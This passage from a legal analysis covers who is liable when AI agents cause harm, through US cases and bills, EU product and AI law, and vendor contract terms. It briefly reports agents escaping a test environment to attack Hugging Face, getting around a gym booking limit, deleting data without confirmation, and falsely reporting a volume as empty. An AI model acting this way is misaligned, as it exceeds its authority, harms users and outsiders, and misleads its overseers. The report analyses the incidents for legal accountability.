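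The full Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on which computers communicated with which. At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against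 Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot use as a defence the claim that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (quoted in GovBuddy's *AB 316*). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

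The statute defines artificial intelligence partly by its ability to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Tokens can influence a storage system through a harness, so a developer can't argue that its model falls outside this definition because it produces only tokens.

AB 316 leaves other defences available. A defendant can present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". In the vol-204 case, the defences might look like this:

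| What the defendant says | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The agent deleted the volume by itself, so we are not liable." | Barred |
| "Our software did not contribute to the deletion." | Allowed, as evidence on causation |
| "Nobody could have predicted a deletion like this." | Allowed, as evidence on foreseeability |
| "The company gave the agent a key to every volume." | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
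| "Our model only wrote text, and another company's harness ran it." | Probably allowed, as evidence on causation or another party's fault |

In the last row, a company can still make the token argument, that the model only wrote text, because it is nearly the opposite of the barred defence that the AI acted autonomously. It blames whoever executed the text rather than the model. A defendant might also restate the barred defence as a claim that the model's autonomy made the harm unforeseeable. Judges will have to decide whether such a claim is real evidence about what the company could have known or the barred defence reworded.

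The law doesn't create a new right to compensation or relieve the claimant of proving fault. In a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), supporters say it clarifies what even the bill's opponents agreed should be the law. In practice, it saves claimants from spending time and money answering one bad argument.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would deal with the missing intent in hacking cases. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two groups that the AI Agent Accountability Act would reach:

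- Operators would be liable under the CFAA if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences. A claimant would no longer need to find a person who intended the intrusion. Developers would be held to a test close to negligence but could go to prison, which is a severe penalty for failing to take reasonable care.

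MeriTalk's description does not make clear who has to be reckless. It uses "recklessly" to describe the agent, although recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". This wording applies recklessness to the users, so nobody has to decide whether a model can be reckless.

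The bill would probably matter most in cases like Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, where an agent entered someone else's system. It would do little for a company like the one that lost vol-204, whose own agent used the company's key. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) described what would follow "if it passes".

### The dispute over strict liability

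Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a few dangerous activities, and Weil's examples are blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. A person who keeps a tiger in a well-built cage is still liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour.

Weil argues that developing frontier AI (the most capable models) belongs in this category because it remains dangerous even when developers take reasonable care. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test environment. He considers these precautions "not obviously careless", yet the agents escaped. If a court found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, Hugging Face would get nothing under negligence law. Strict liability would make OpenAI pay without a dispute over what a reasonable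 laboratory would have done.

Steven Shavell's "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) adds an economic argument for strict liability. Negligence encourages care but doesn't discourage a careful company from doing too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose a developer has taken every reasonable precaution, and each further test run is worth 60 cents to it but causes outsiders an average of $1 in harm. Under negligence, the developer doesn't pay for that harm, so it keeps running tests, whereas under strict liability it loses 40 cents on each run and stops.

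Neither rule works well if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. Weil therefore suggests compulsory insurance, starting before a model's public release, and punitive damages proportional to the uninsurable risks the developer took. Such damages would punish a developer for a disaster that could have happened but did not, and courts would have to estimate its probability with very little data.

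The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. The traditional rule partly supports his prediction, because courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and many people now use AI agents. Training a frontier model is much less common, so Weil's argument for strict liability is stronger against the few companies that do it than against the businesses that deploy their products.

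The negligence standard is also worth keeping because model developers don't control everything that makes an agent dangerous. If developers paid for every loss, they would in effect insure deployers who give agents unrestricted keys, and those deployers would have less reason to be careful. Courts can reduce this problem by lowering compensation when the claimant was also at fault, but that doesn't help when the victim is an innocent outsider.

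Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a middle position, according to Weil. They apply when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor any intermediary that adapted the model or built scaffolding for it intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer is liable, however careful it was. In a case like PocketOS, the developer could argue that leaving an overpowered key in a file was negligent, so strict liability did not apply. The victims would then have to prove negligence. The bills would matter more when an agent harms someone even though everyone else involved was careful.

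### Dividing fault by the interaction

When both a user and a developer may be at fault, a court can divide responsibility by examining the user's interaction with the agent. This interaction-based framework starts with the user's request, then considers what the agent disclosed, how the user responded, and whether the developer had designed the agent to ask when a request was unclear. The table applies it to four versions of the vol-204 case, assuming that one company developed both the model and the harness.

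| Interaction | User's fault | Developer's fault |
|---|---|---|
| The user names vol-204, and the agent deletes it | High, if the user should have checked its contents | Low, unless a warning was an obvious precaution |
| The user writes "free up some storage", and the agent deletes vol-204 without asking | Low | High, if the developer could have made the agent ask |
| The agent warns that vol-204 holds live bookings, and the user tells it to continue | High | Low |
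| The agent wrongly reports that vol-204 is empty, and the user approves the deletion | Low, unless the user had reason to doubt the report | High, if better design would have prevented the false report |

Under comparative fault, which most American states use in some form, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. If it found the user 30% at fault and the developer 70%, a user who had lost $100,000 would recover $70,000. The jury bases these percentages on how careless it judges each party to have been, so they need not match shares calculated from experiments on the model and harness.

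The token argument has little effect on this approach, because the developer's fault lies in its design choices. The developer can be at fault for not making the model check with the user, whether or not the model "acted". The user's messages also matter here. A vague request and a reckless one may both be necessary for the same loss, so the but-for test cannot distinguish between them.

The framework works best when the user and the agent exchange several messages and someone keeps a record. With automatic approval, the record may contain only one instruction followed by hours of tool calls, which gives little evidence of the user's care beyond the decision to leave the agent unsupervised. Dividing responsibility between user and developer also leaves out the deployer who issued the key and any separate harness maker. Lior told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed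 to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

In the gym case, the user kept going after the agent told him it had got around the booking limit. A court could reasonably assign him little fault for the early bookings and much more for the stranger's lost place.

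## Product liability and duties set by role

In product liability, a claimant usually has to prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. This could help people harmed by an AI agent, since they can rarely find out how the vendor trained or tested it. They still have to show that the software counts as a product and that the law covers their kind of loss.

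### Software under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent that went on sale earlier stays under the old law, but it counts as a new product if an update substantially modifies it.

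The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so nobody can use the directive to sue over the contents of an e-book. A model developer might therefore repeat the token argument and claim that its model's output is only information. That defence is plausible when a chatbot gives a reader bad advice. It is weaker for a tool call, because the claimant is complaining about software that deleted something, and the directive's preamble describes software as "capable of causing damage through its execution". The directive also treats design files for 3D printers and milling machines as products, because they let a machine make an object automatically. That rule is limited to physical objects, so it does not cover tool calls, but a machine carries out tool calls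 much as it carries out the instructions in a design file.

The directive exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a free harness are not liable under it, but a company that builds their harness into a paid product is liable for its defects.

### A consumer's deleted photographs

Suppose Ana pays for an app that organises her files. The app's maker wrote the harness and rents the model from a model developer. Ana types "free up some storage", and the agent permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. She has no backup, and a recovery firm charges her €2,000 to restore the photographs.

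The app maker is the manufacturer. The model is a component, a term that includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs to work. The app maker chose the model and built it into the app, so the model was within the app maker's control. The app maker is therefore liable for defects in the model as well as in the harness. The model developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. If the developer is based outside the EU, Ana can claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

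The result could change if the app let Ana connect any model she chose. A manufacturer does not consent to a connection just by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. The app maker would then be liable for defects in its own app, and Ana would have to claim against the model developer for defects in the model.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it, including when they aren't concentrating, so an app maker can't assume that customers will read every permission prompt. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't make an unsafe agent safe. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. But the existence of a better product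 does not by itself prove a defect, so Ana would need more than evidence that a rival's agent deletes fewer files by mistake.

Ana has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions to help her.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
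| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

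The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. The app maker would reply that Ana had asked the agent to free up storage, which usually involves deleting something. She may do better with the last presumption, which would require her to explain why proof was too difficult, but not how the AI system worked. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. American product liability has a similar malfunction doctrine, which Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests extending to negligence claims against developers of large general-purpose models.

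A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge at the time. After the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, few vendors could use that defence for an agent that destroys data. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software or an update within its control. An app maker that replaces the model is therefore liable if the new one makes the app defective.

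The model developer has its own defence, which resembles the token argument. A component maker is not liable if the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The developer could argue that its model was sound and that the app was unsafe only because the harness ran deletions without asking. In the invented test of careful and careless parts, the developer could attribute much of the danger to the careless harness, but it would struggle to explain why its model still destroyed data in 4% of runs with a careful harness.

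If both companies are liable, Ana can claim the whole €2,000 from either. The one that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law, and their relative shares matter only at that point. Neither company can reduce Ana's compensation by blaming an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw in the app, though a court can reduce it if she was negligent. Contract terms cannot exclude or limit the companies' liability to her.

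### The same loss in a business

The company that lost vol-204 could not recover anything under the directive, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if it is also used privately. PocketOS and the car rental companies would be in the same position. Their customers could not claim for the cost of a missed trip either, because a purely financial loss does not trigger liability.

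The rule for data is stricter than the rule for physical property. Suppose a freelance photographer keeps family and client pictures in the same folder and prints both on the same printer. If a defective agent ruins the printer, she can claim, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for work. If the agent deletes the folder, she probably can't claim for the client pictures, and might have to argue that the family pictures are separate data. According to the preamble, the exclusion of work data is meant to avoid too many lawsuits. Because of this exclusion, the directive covers few of the losses that companies have suffered from agents so far.

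Businesses can be defendants, however. The definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. If a photo-storage company builds its own agent and the agent destroys customers' family pictures, those customers may have a claim against the company as the agent's manufacturer.

### AI systems as products in American courts

Whether software is a product is less settled in the United States, where product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way.

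In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guidebook to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because the charts are technical tools. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to produce its intended result. A tool call is even less like a guidebook than a chart is, because it can run without anyone reading it, while a pilot still has to read the chart.

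*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), decided by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the best-known American ruling on treating an AI system as a product. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character A.I., an app for conversations with AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also declined at that stage to hold that the model's output was protected speech.

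That distinction would probably help someone suing over a tool call, because the claimant could object to an agent deleting data without confirmation rather than to any idea the model expressed. But the ruling was preliminary. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Other courts are free to disagree. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, says that existing law has produced "inconsistent" results for software and AI models. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in showing that a new law is necessary, but lawyers who advise businesses are also cautious. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects claimants to argue that an agent was defectively designed because it did not require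 human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would then probably consider whether a safer design was feasible, which would make the claim similar to one for negligence.

### Is a model a raw material or a defective part?

Under the American component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a sound part is generally not liable when another company makes an unsafe product from it. The *Garcia* ruling sets out two situations in which the supplier is liable:

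- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

Garcia also sued Google, claiming that the model behind the app was first built at Google and that Google had supplied technology and the processors the app needed. Conway held that these allegations were enough for a claim against Google as a component maker. Google would not have been a supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what it had published. She also cited a case in which the court held that designing seats with the carmaker Saturn did not alone make a company a substantial participant. Google denied having created any component of the app, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

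A model developer that only publishes a guide to tool calls would probably not be substantially participating in the integration of its model into a customer's product, because technical advice alone is not enough under the *Restatement*. A developer that helps a customer design its permission gate, or trains a model together with that customer's harness, is more exposed to liability. If the developer sells the model and harness as one agent, it has supplied the finished product and can't rely on the component parts doctrine.

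Developers could also compare their models to raw materials. According to the *Restatement*, a basic material such as sand or gravel cannot be defectively designed, and a manufacturer that puts it to a bad use is responsible. Courts have applied similar reasoning to more sophisticated materials. In the *TMJ Implants* litigation (1996), patients sued DuPont because a manufacturer had used its Teflon in jaw implants that broke down. The Eighth Circuit ruled for DuPont, reasoning that Teflon was safe for many other purposes and that making its supplier study every customer's product would be a heavy burden.

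A general-purpose model resembles a raw material such as sand in that it has many uses, and its developer can't inspect every harness that calls it. But the developer chooses which outputs to reward in training, and many developers train their models specifically to make tool calls. A claimant could cite comparisons like the one in *V³AST-Bench*, where equally capable models in the same harness differed widely in safety, as evidence that a safer model was feasible.

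The comparison with raw materials has another weakness, which is that raw materials can also be defective, as contaminated gravel is. A model that occasionally deletes data nobody mentioned, while running in a reasonably designed harness, is more like contaminated gravel than good gravel in a badly built road. The developer's defence is strongest when the model did something the harness maker could have expected, such as deleting a volume the user had named.

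The doctrine also assumes that someone chose the parts. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes agents that, while running, pass parts of a task to other companies' agents. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had assembled a product from parts it never selected. The EU directive's concept of control gives a partial answer, because it covers components that a manufacturer authorises others to connect. A manufacturer that only leaves a connection technically possible has not consented to whichever agent is connected. Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs at every handover between agents and suggests, as one option, presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible.

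### Roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) gives companies duties based on their roles, and these duties apply before anything goes wrong. The Act does not entitle victims to compensation. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, as Artificial Impact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* notes.

The Act's preamble states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. A harness supplies such components. A company that combines a harness with a model and sells the result under its own name is therefore the provider of an AI system, even if it did not train the model. If the company in the vol-204 case had written its own harness, it would be both the provider and the deployer.

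| Role under the Act | Who holds it in the vol-204 case | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Model developer | Document the model and explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess risks and report serious incidents |
| Provider of an AI system | Company that sells the agent, or builds it for its own use | For high-risk systems, manage risks, enable logging and design for human oversight |
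| Deployer | Company that uses the agent | For high-risk systems, follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs |

Most of the duties in the lower two rows apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that tidies a company's storage would not normally count as high-risk, even if it could destroy a lot of data. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

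Once they apply, these duties could help claimants like Ana. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can trigger the product liability directive's presumption of a defect, and the preamble gives missing logging functions as an example. A consumer harmed by a high-risk agent that kept no logs could then use that failure as evidence against the vendor.

A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that buys a general office agent and sets it to reject job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. For models, the threshold is different. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company becomes a model's provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the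 original training. Writing a harness or a system prompt involves no training, so it doesn't meet this threshold.

Switching off permission prompts is a harder case. Under both the AI Act and the product liability directive, whether a change is substantial depends partly on whether the original provider or manufacturer foresaw it. A vendor that offers a setting to remove all approvals can hardly claim that it didn't foresee customers using it. A customer who uses the setting may be careless, but probably doesn't become the manufacturer of a new product. A customer who rewrites the harness to bypass an approval step that the vendor provides no setting to disable is more likely to become one.

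Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that legislators did not draft the Act with agents in mind. For example, it requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with suppliers of its tools and components, which works poorly if the agent picks a tool while it is running. Srinivasan notes that the deployer may not even know which other agents its own agent called. The Act fits the most capable models better, because their developers have duties whichever harness a customer uses. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

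If the gym booking had happened in the EU, few duties might have applied under the AI Act. The user would have none, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also exempts most free, open-source systems that are not high-risk. Anthropic would still have duties as a model provider, but these would not include checking the gym's software or the user's harness.

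### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework aimed specifically at agents. It is voluntary, and has four main recommendations:

- Assess the risks in advance, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- Make people meaningfully accountable, including by deciding which actions need human approval.
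- Use technical controls and tests throughout the agent's life.
- Give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

For vol-204, this advice is more useful than the AI Act, because it covers ordinary business agents and deals directly with credentials and approvals. A company that followed it would have restricted the key to temporary files and required approval for permanent deletions. The framework also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, which can lead people to approve prompts without reading them. Its weakness is that no regulator can fine a company just for ignoring it, though a court might still treat it as evidence of what a reasonable company would do.

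### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing harm to human choices in five layers. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The right-hand column applies his layers to vol-204.

| Layer | Choices it covers | Example |
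|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The developer rewards completed tasks, whatever else the model deletes |
| Training and alignment | Data, architecture and feedback | The developer includes few tasks in which the model should ask before deleting |
| Deployment | Audience, permissions and safeguards | The company issues a key to every volume |
| Use | Instructions and attempts to manipulate the system | The employee types "free up some storage" |
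| Ongoing care | Monitoring and response to failures | The vendor ignores reports of earlier deletions |

For each layer, Hilbert would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility under the applicable law. He does not think a formula can assign percentages of fault. He also argues that companies are responsible for known kinds of failure even if they can't predict each output, a direct reply to Matthias's responsibility gap.

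The layers could help a claimant look beyond the last tool call in the log. Training rewards and ignored complaints don't appear there, but they may explain why the call was likely. The harness doesn't have its own layer, so a missing permission prompt falls under deployment, along with an overly broad key. Different companies may have made those two choices, and an investigator who identified only the layer would not know which one to sue.

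Hilbert's legal proposals resemble parts of the EU directive. He suggests a presumption that could require companies to show they took adequate care when foreseeable harm occurs. For harm that can't be divided among those responsible, he uses the model of Superfund, the American hazardous waste cleanup law, which can make one polluter pay the entire cost. In the EU, Ana would already have comparable help proving her case and could claim her full loss from either company. His proposals would add most for American claimants and for businesses, which the directive does not cover.

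### The layered accountability framework

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) deals with the harness more directly. It reviews 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents, and organises accountability for language model applications into four layers: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. It also distinguishes between providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build the prompts, tools and interfaces around it; deployers, who put the system into use; and overseers, who monitor it. A harness maker is an integrator, so its choices are treated as separate from the deployer's.

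In one of their examples, a program checks a model's claims against reference documents. If the documents support three out of four claims, the score is 0.75. A threshold of 0.85 would send the answer to a person for review, while lowering it to 0.7 would let the answer through. Chaturvedi and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as a decision about accountability as well as a technical one, and want a record of the reasons for it. The same could apply to a permission gate that asks a person only about deletions above a certain size. If the gate let vol-204 through, the record would show who had chosen the limit and why.

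Chaturvedi and colleagues describe their framework as an unvalidated synthesis of existing work, and it has no legal force. It also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's high-risk duties, but that date was postponed. Its criticism of human oversight is still useful to anyone drafting a rule or a company policy. They found that writers often call for oversight without specifying who reviews the output, what evidence that person receives and whether they can overrule the system. A policy that "a human must approve deletions" omits all three details. The employee who approves the deletion of vol-204 may be the wrong person to ask, may see only a volume number, and may have no way to stop an agent that tries again with a different command.

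## Vendor terms, indemnities and insurance

A contract between businesses often determines who pays for an agent's mistake. *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), by the law firm Barnes Law, explains that a business using AI may have to compensate its own customer, and that its contract with the AI vendor can then determine who bears the loss. Vendors write most of these contracts, and the businesses buying from them usually accept with a click.

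A disclaimer withdraws promises about how well a product works. A cap limits how much one party can owe the other. An indemnity is a promise to pay when a third party sues the other party.

### What the terms provide

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which bind a business once it accepts them or first uses the service, make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account". The customer must also evaluate whether an output is suitable before using it, "including where human review is appropriate". A person can evaluate a draft letter by reading it, but an agent's harness uses the output as soon as it arrives, so the customer has to evaluate tool calls through a permission gate and rules set beforehand. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms addresses agents more directly, making users responsible for all "Actions" that the service takes based on their inputs.

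The trade publication Reworked reports that OpenAI supplies its services "as is". According to Reworked, the major providers exclude consequential losses, such as sales lost after a system fails, and typically cap damages at the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would defend business customers against copyright claims. Loyal Agents, a project that surveyed providers' terms, found that OpenAI's business agreement expressly rules out an agency relationship. This would make it harder for a customer to argue that OpenAI owes them the loyalty a human agent owes a principal.

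Companies that build harnesses and tools take a similar approach. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for all uses of its services, which include the programming agent Devin. Its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (last updated 15 January 2026) incorporate the customer's order form, in which a large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Docker, which sells tools for building and running agents, goes further in a clause quoted in PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, disclaiming liability for anything an AI agent does or fails to do, even if the action was foreseeable.

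On 9 November 2026, Dickinson Wright reported that a major provider's updated terms made business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider appears to be Meta. *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, in the National Law Review, quotes the same phrase from terms that Meta planned to introduce on 30 October. Under the quoted clause, customers "assume any and all risks" of the AI features and the content those features produce.

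The clause may not be in force. Legal 500's *I Almost Told The Reporter There Was Nothing Here* (23 November 2026) reports that Meta paused the new terms indefinitely after objections to a different provision. That provision would have let Meta collect content from business users' websites.

Meta's separate terms for business AI also require the business to indemnify Meta. If a business's agent on WhatsApp misstates a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did, the business could face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence. National Law Review points out that the business has the least insight into how the model behaves.

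| Vendor | Who answers for the agent's actions | Limits on the vendor's liability | Who covers outsiders' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer, for all activity under its account | "As is"; excludes consequential losses, including lost data and profits; cap of twelve months' fees | Anthropic, for intellectual property claims; customer, for claims about its inputs or policy violations |
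| OpenAI | Customer, for how it uses outputs | "As is"; twelve months' fees is the typical cap among major providers | OpenAI, for copyright claims |
| Meta (due 30 October 2026, reportedly paused) | Customer alone | "As is"; business AI terms exclude lost profits and revenue | Customer, for claims arising from its business agents |
| Docker | Customer | No liability for an agent's actions | Customer, for claims arising from an agent's actions |

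The companies whose systems an agent acts on also set terms. Vercel, a hosting company, explains in *Updates to legal terms June 2026* that its marketplace terms now treat third-party tools as authorised users, whose actions bind the customer. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, interprets Vercel's as applying to costs that an agent incurs without human approval. PromptArmor quotes terms from the bank Chase that hold the deployer responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". If the storage provider had a clause like Chase's, the deployer would probably be responsible for the deletion of vol-204 whether or not "free up some storage" had authorised it.

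### A $500,000 loss

Suppose that losing vol-204 costs the company $500,000, and that it paid its vendor $12,000 in fees over the previous twelve months. Assume that the contract caps damages at those fees and contains no other limits. If the company proves its claim, it recovers

min($500,000, $12,000) = $12,000

and bears the other $488,000 itself, or 97.6% of the loss.

Under Anthropic's actual terms, the company might recover less. They exclude consequential and indirect damages, "including lost profits, business, contracts, revenue, goodwill, production, anticipated savings, or data". If $400,000 of the loss is cancelled bookings and $100,000 is the cost of reconstructing the records, Anthropic could argue that the clause excludes all of it. The company could reply that the reconstruction was a direct loss, and that the clause lists lost revenue and data only as examples of indirect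 losses. Even if the company won both points, the cap would limit its recovery to $12,000. A customer that had joined two months earlier and paid $2,000 could recover no more than $2,000.

The cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. Disputes go to arbitration, and a claim worth at most $12,000 may not justify the expense.

Anthropic's liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities, but its indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it is little help to the company if the company's customers sue over the lost bookings. The indemnity also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining the model's outputs with technology Anthropic did not provide, which could include the company's own harness.

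The customer's indemnity to Anthropic is also uncapped. The customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims related to use that violates Anthropic's usage policy. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the version of the policy effective from 12 November requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about individuals. A lender that let an agent reject applicants without oversight could have to pay for Anthropic's defence as well as its own.

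A liability cap can be reasonable because a vendor that charges $1,000 a month doesn't know what each customer's data is worth, while the customer does and can keep a backup. But a low cap reduces the vendor's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose liability is capped at a year's fees, or $12,000, and a better permission gate would cost the vendor $1,000 per customer each year and remove a 1% chance of a $500,000 loss. The gate would prevent $5,000 in expected losses but reduce the vendor's expected liability by only $120. The vendor might still build it to keep its customers, but avoiding damages gives it little reason to.

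Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for more precise terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends an "Agent Scope" schedule, which lists what the agent may do, which systems it may access and when a person must approve an action. The law firm presents this as protection for vendors, who might not expect to be liable for an agent's autonomous actions. It could protect customers too. If the schedule for the storage agent allowed it to delete only temporary files, the customer could much more easily prove that deleting vol-204 was a breach, although the cap would still apply.

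### Promise theory and the user's risk

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* offers a theory that partly supports this division of risk. Its author, Mark Burgess, starts from the rule that no party can make a promise on another's behalf. Whoever receives something can refuse it, so responsibility for accepting it lies with the receiver, who is "downstream" of the sender. He applies this to an agent as follows:

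1. The model is responsible for accepting a prompt and responding to it.
2. The wrapper (his name for the coordinating program, or harness) receives the response and is responsible for deciding whether to act on it.
3. The wrapper must therefore shield the user from harm and clean up any mess involving third parties.
4. The user has the final responsibility, having chosen to use the whole chain.

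Burgess adds that terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, leaving the provider responsible only for serious bugs.

The second and third steps are good engineering advice, but the theory is less convincing as an account of responsibility. It assumes that anyone able to refuse also knows enough to refuse sensibly. The employee who typed "free up some storage" could have declined to use the agent, but knew less about how it behaved than the model developer or harness maker did. Burgess concedes that people often agree to terms with "half a thought in the distant past".

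The third and fourth steps also conflict in practice. If the harness maker has a duty to shield users but its terms transfer the risk to them, the duty has little financial force. The stranger who lost a place in the gym class agreed to nothing, so the idea of a downstream choice doesn't apply to them.

### Where the contract stops

A contract between a vendor and its customer does not bind an injured outsider. The gym member could sue the user or a vendor regardless of their contract terms, which would matter only if the loser tried to pass the cost on. An indemnity is worth no more than the customer's ability to pay. If an agent causes $50 million in damage and the customer has only $1 million, a vendor that loses in court may have to pay the rest of the judgment. A contract also cannot transfer criminal liability, such as the liability that the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would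 create.

Consumer law overrides some vendor terms. EU product liability law bars manufacturers from contracting out of liability to injured consumers. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals reverse some mistaken transactions if an electronic agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that vendors cannot avoid this rule by making customers responsible for an agent's mistakes. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reaches the same conclusion and notes that vendors use confirmation prompts and purchase limits partly for this reason.

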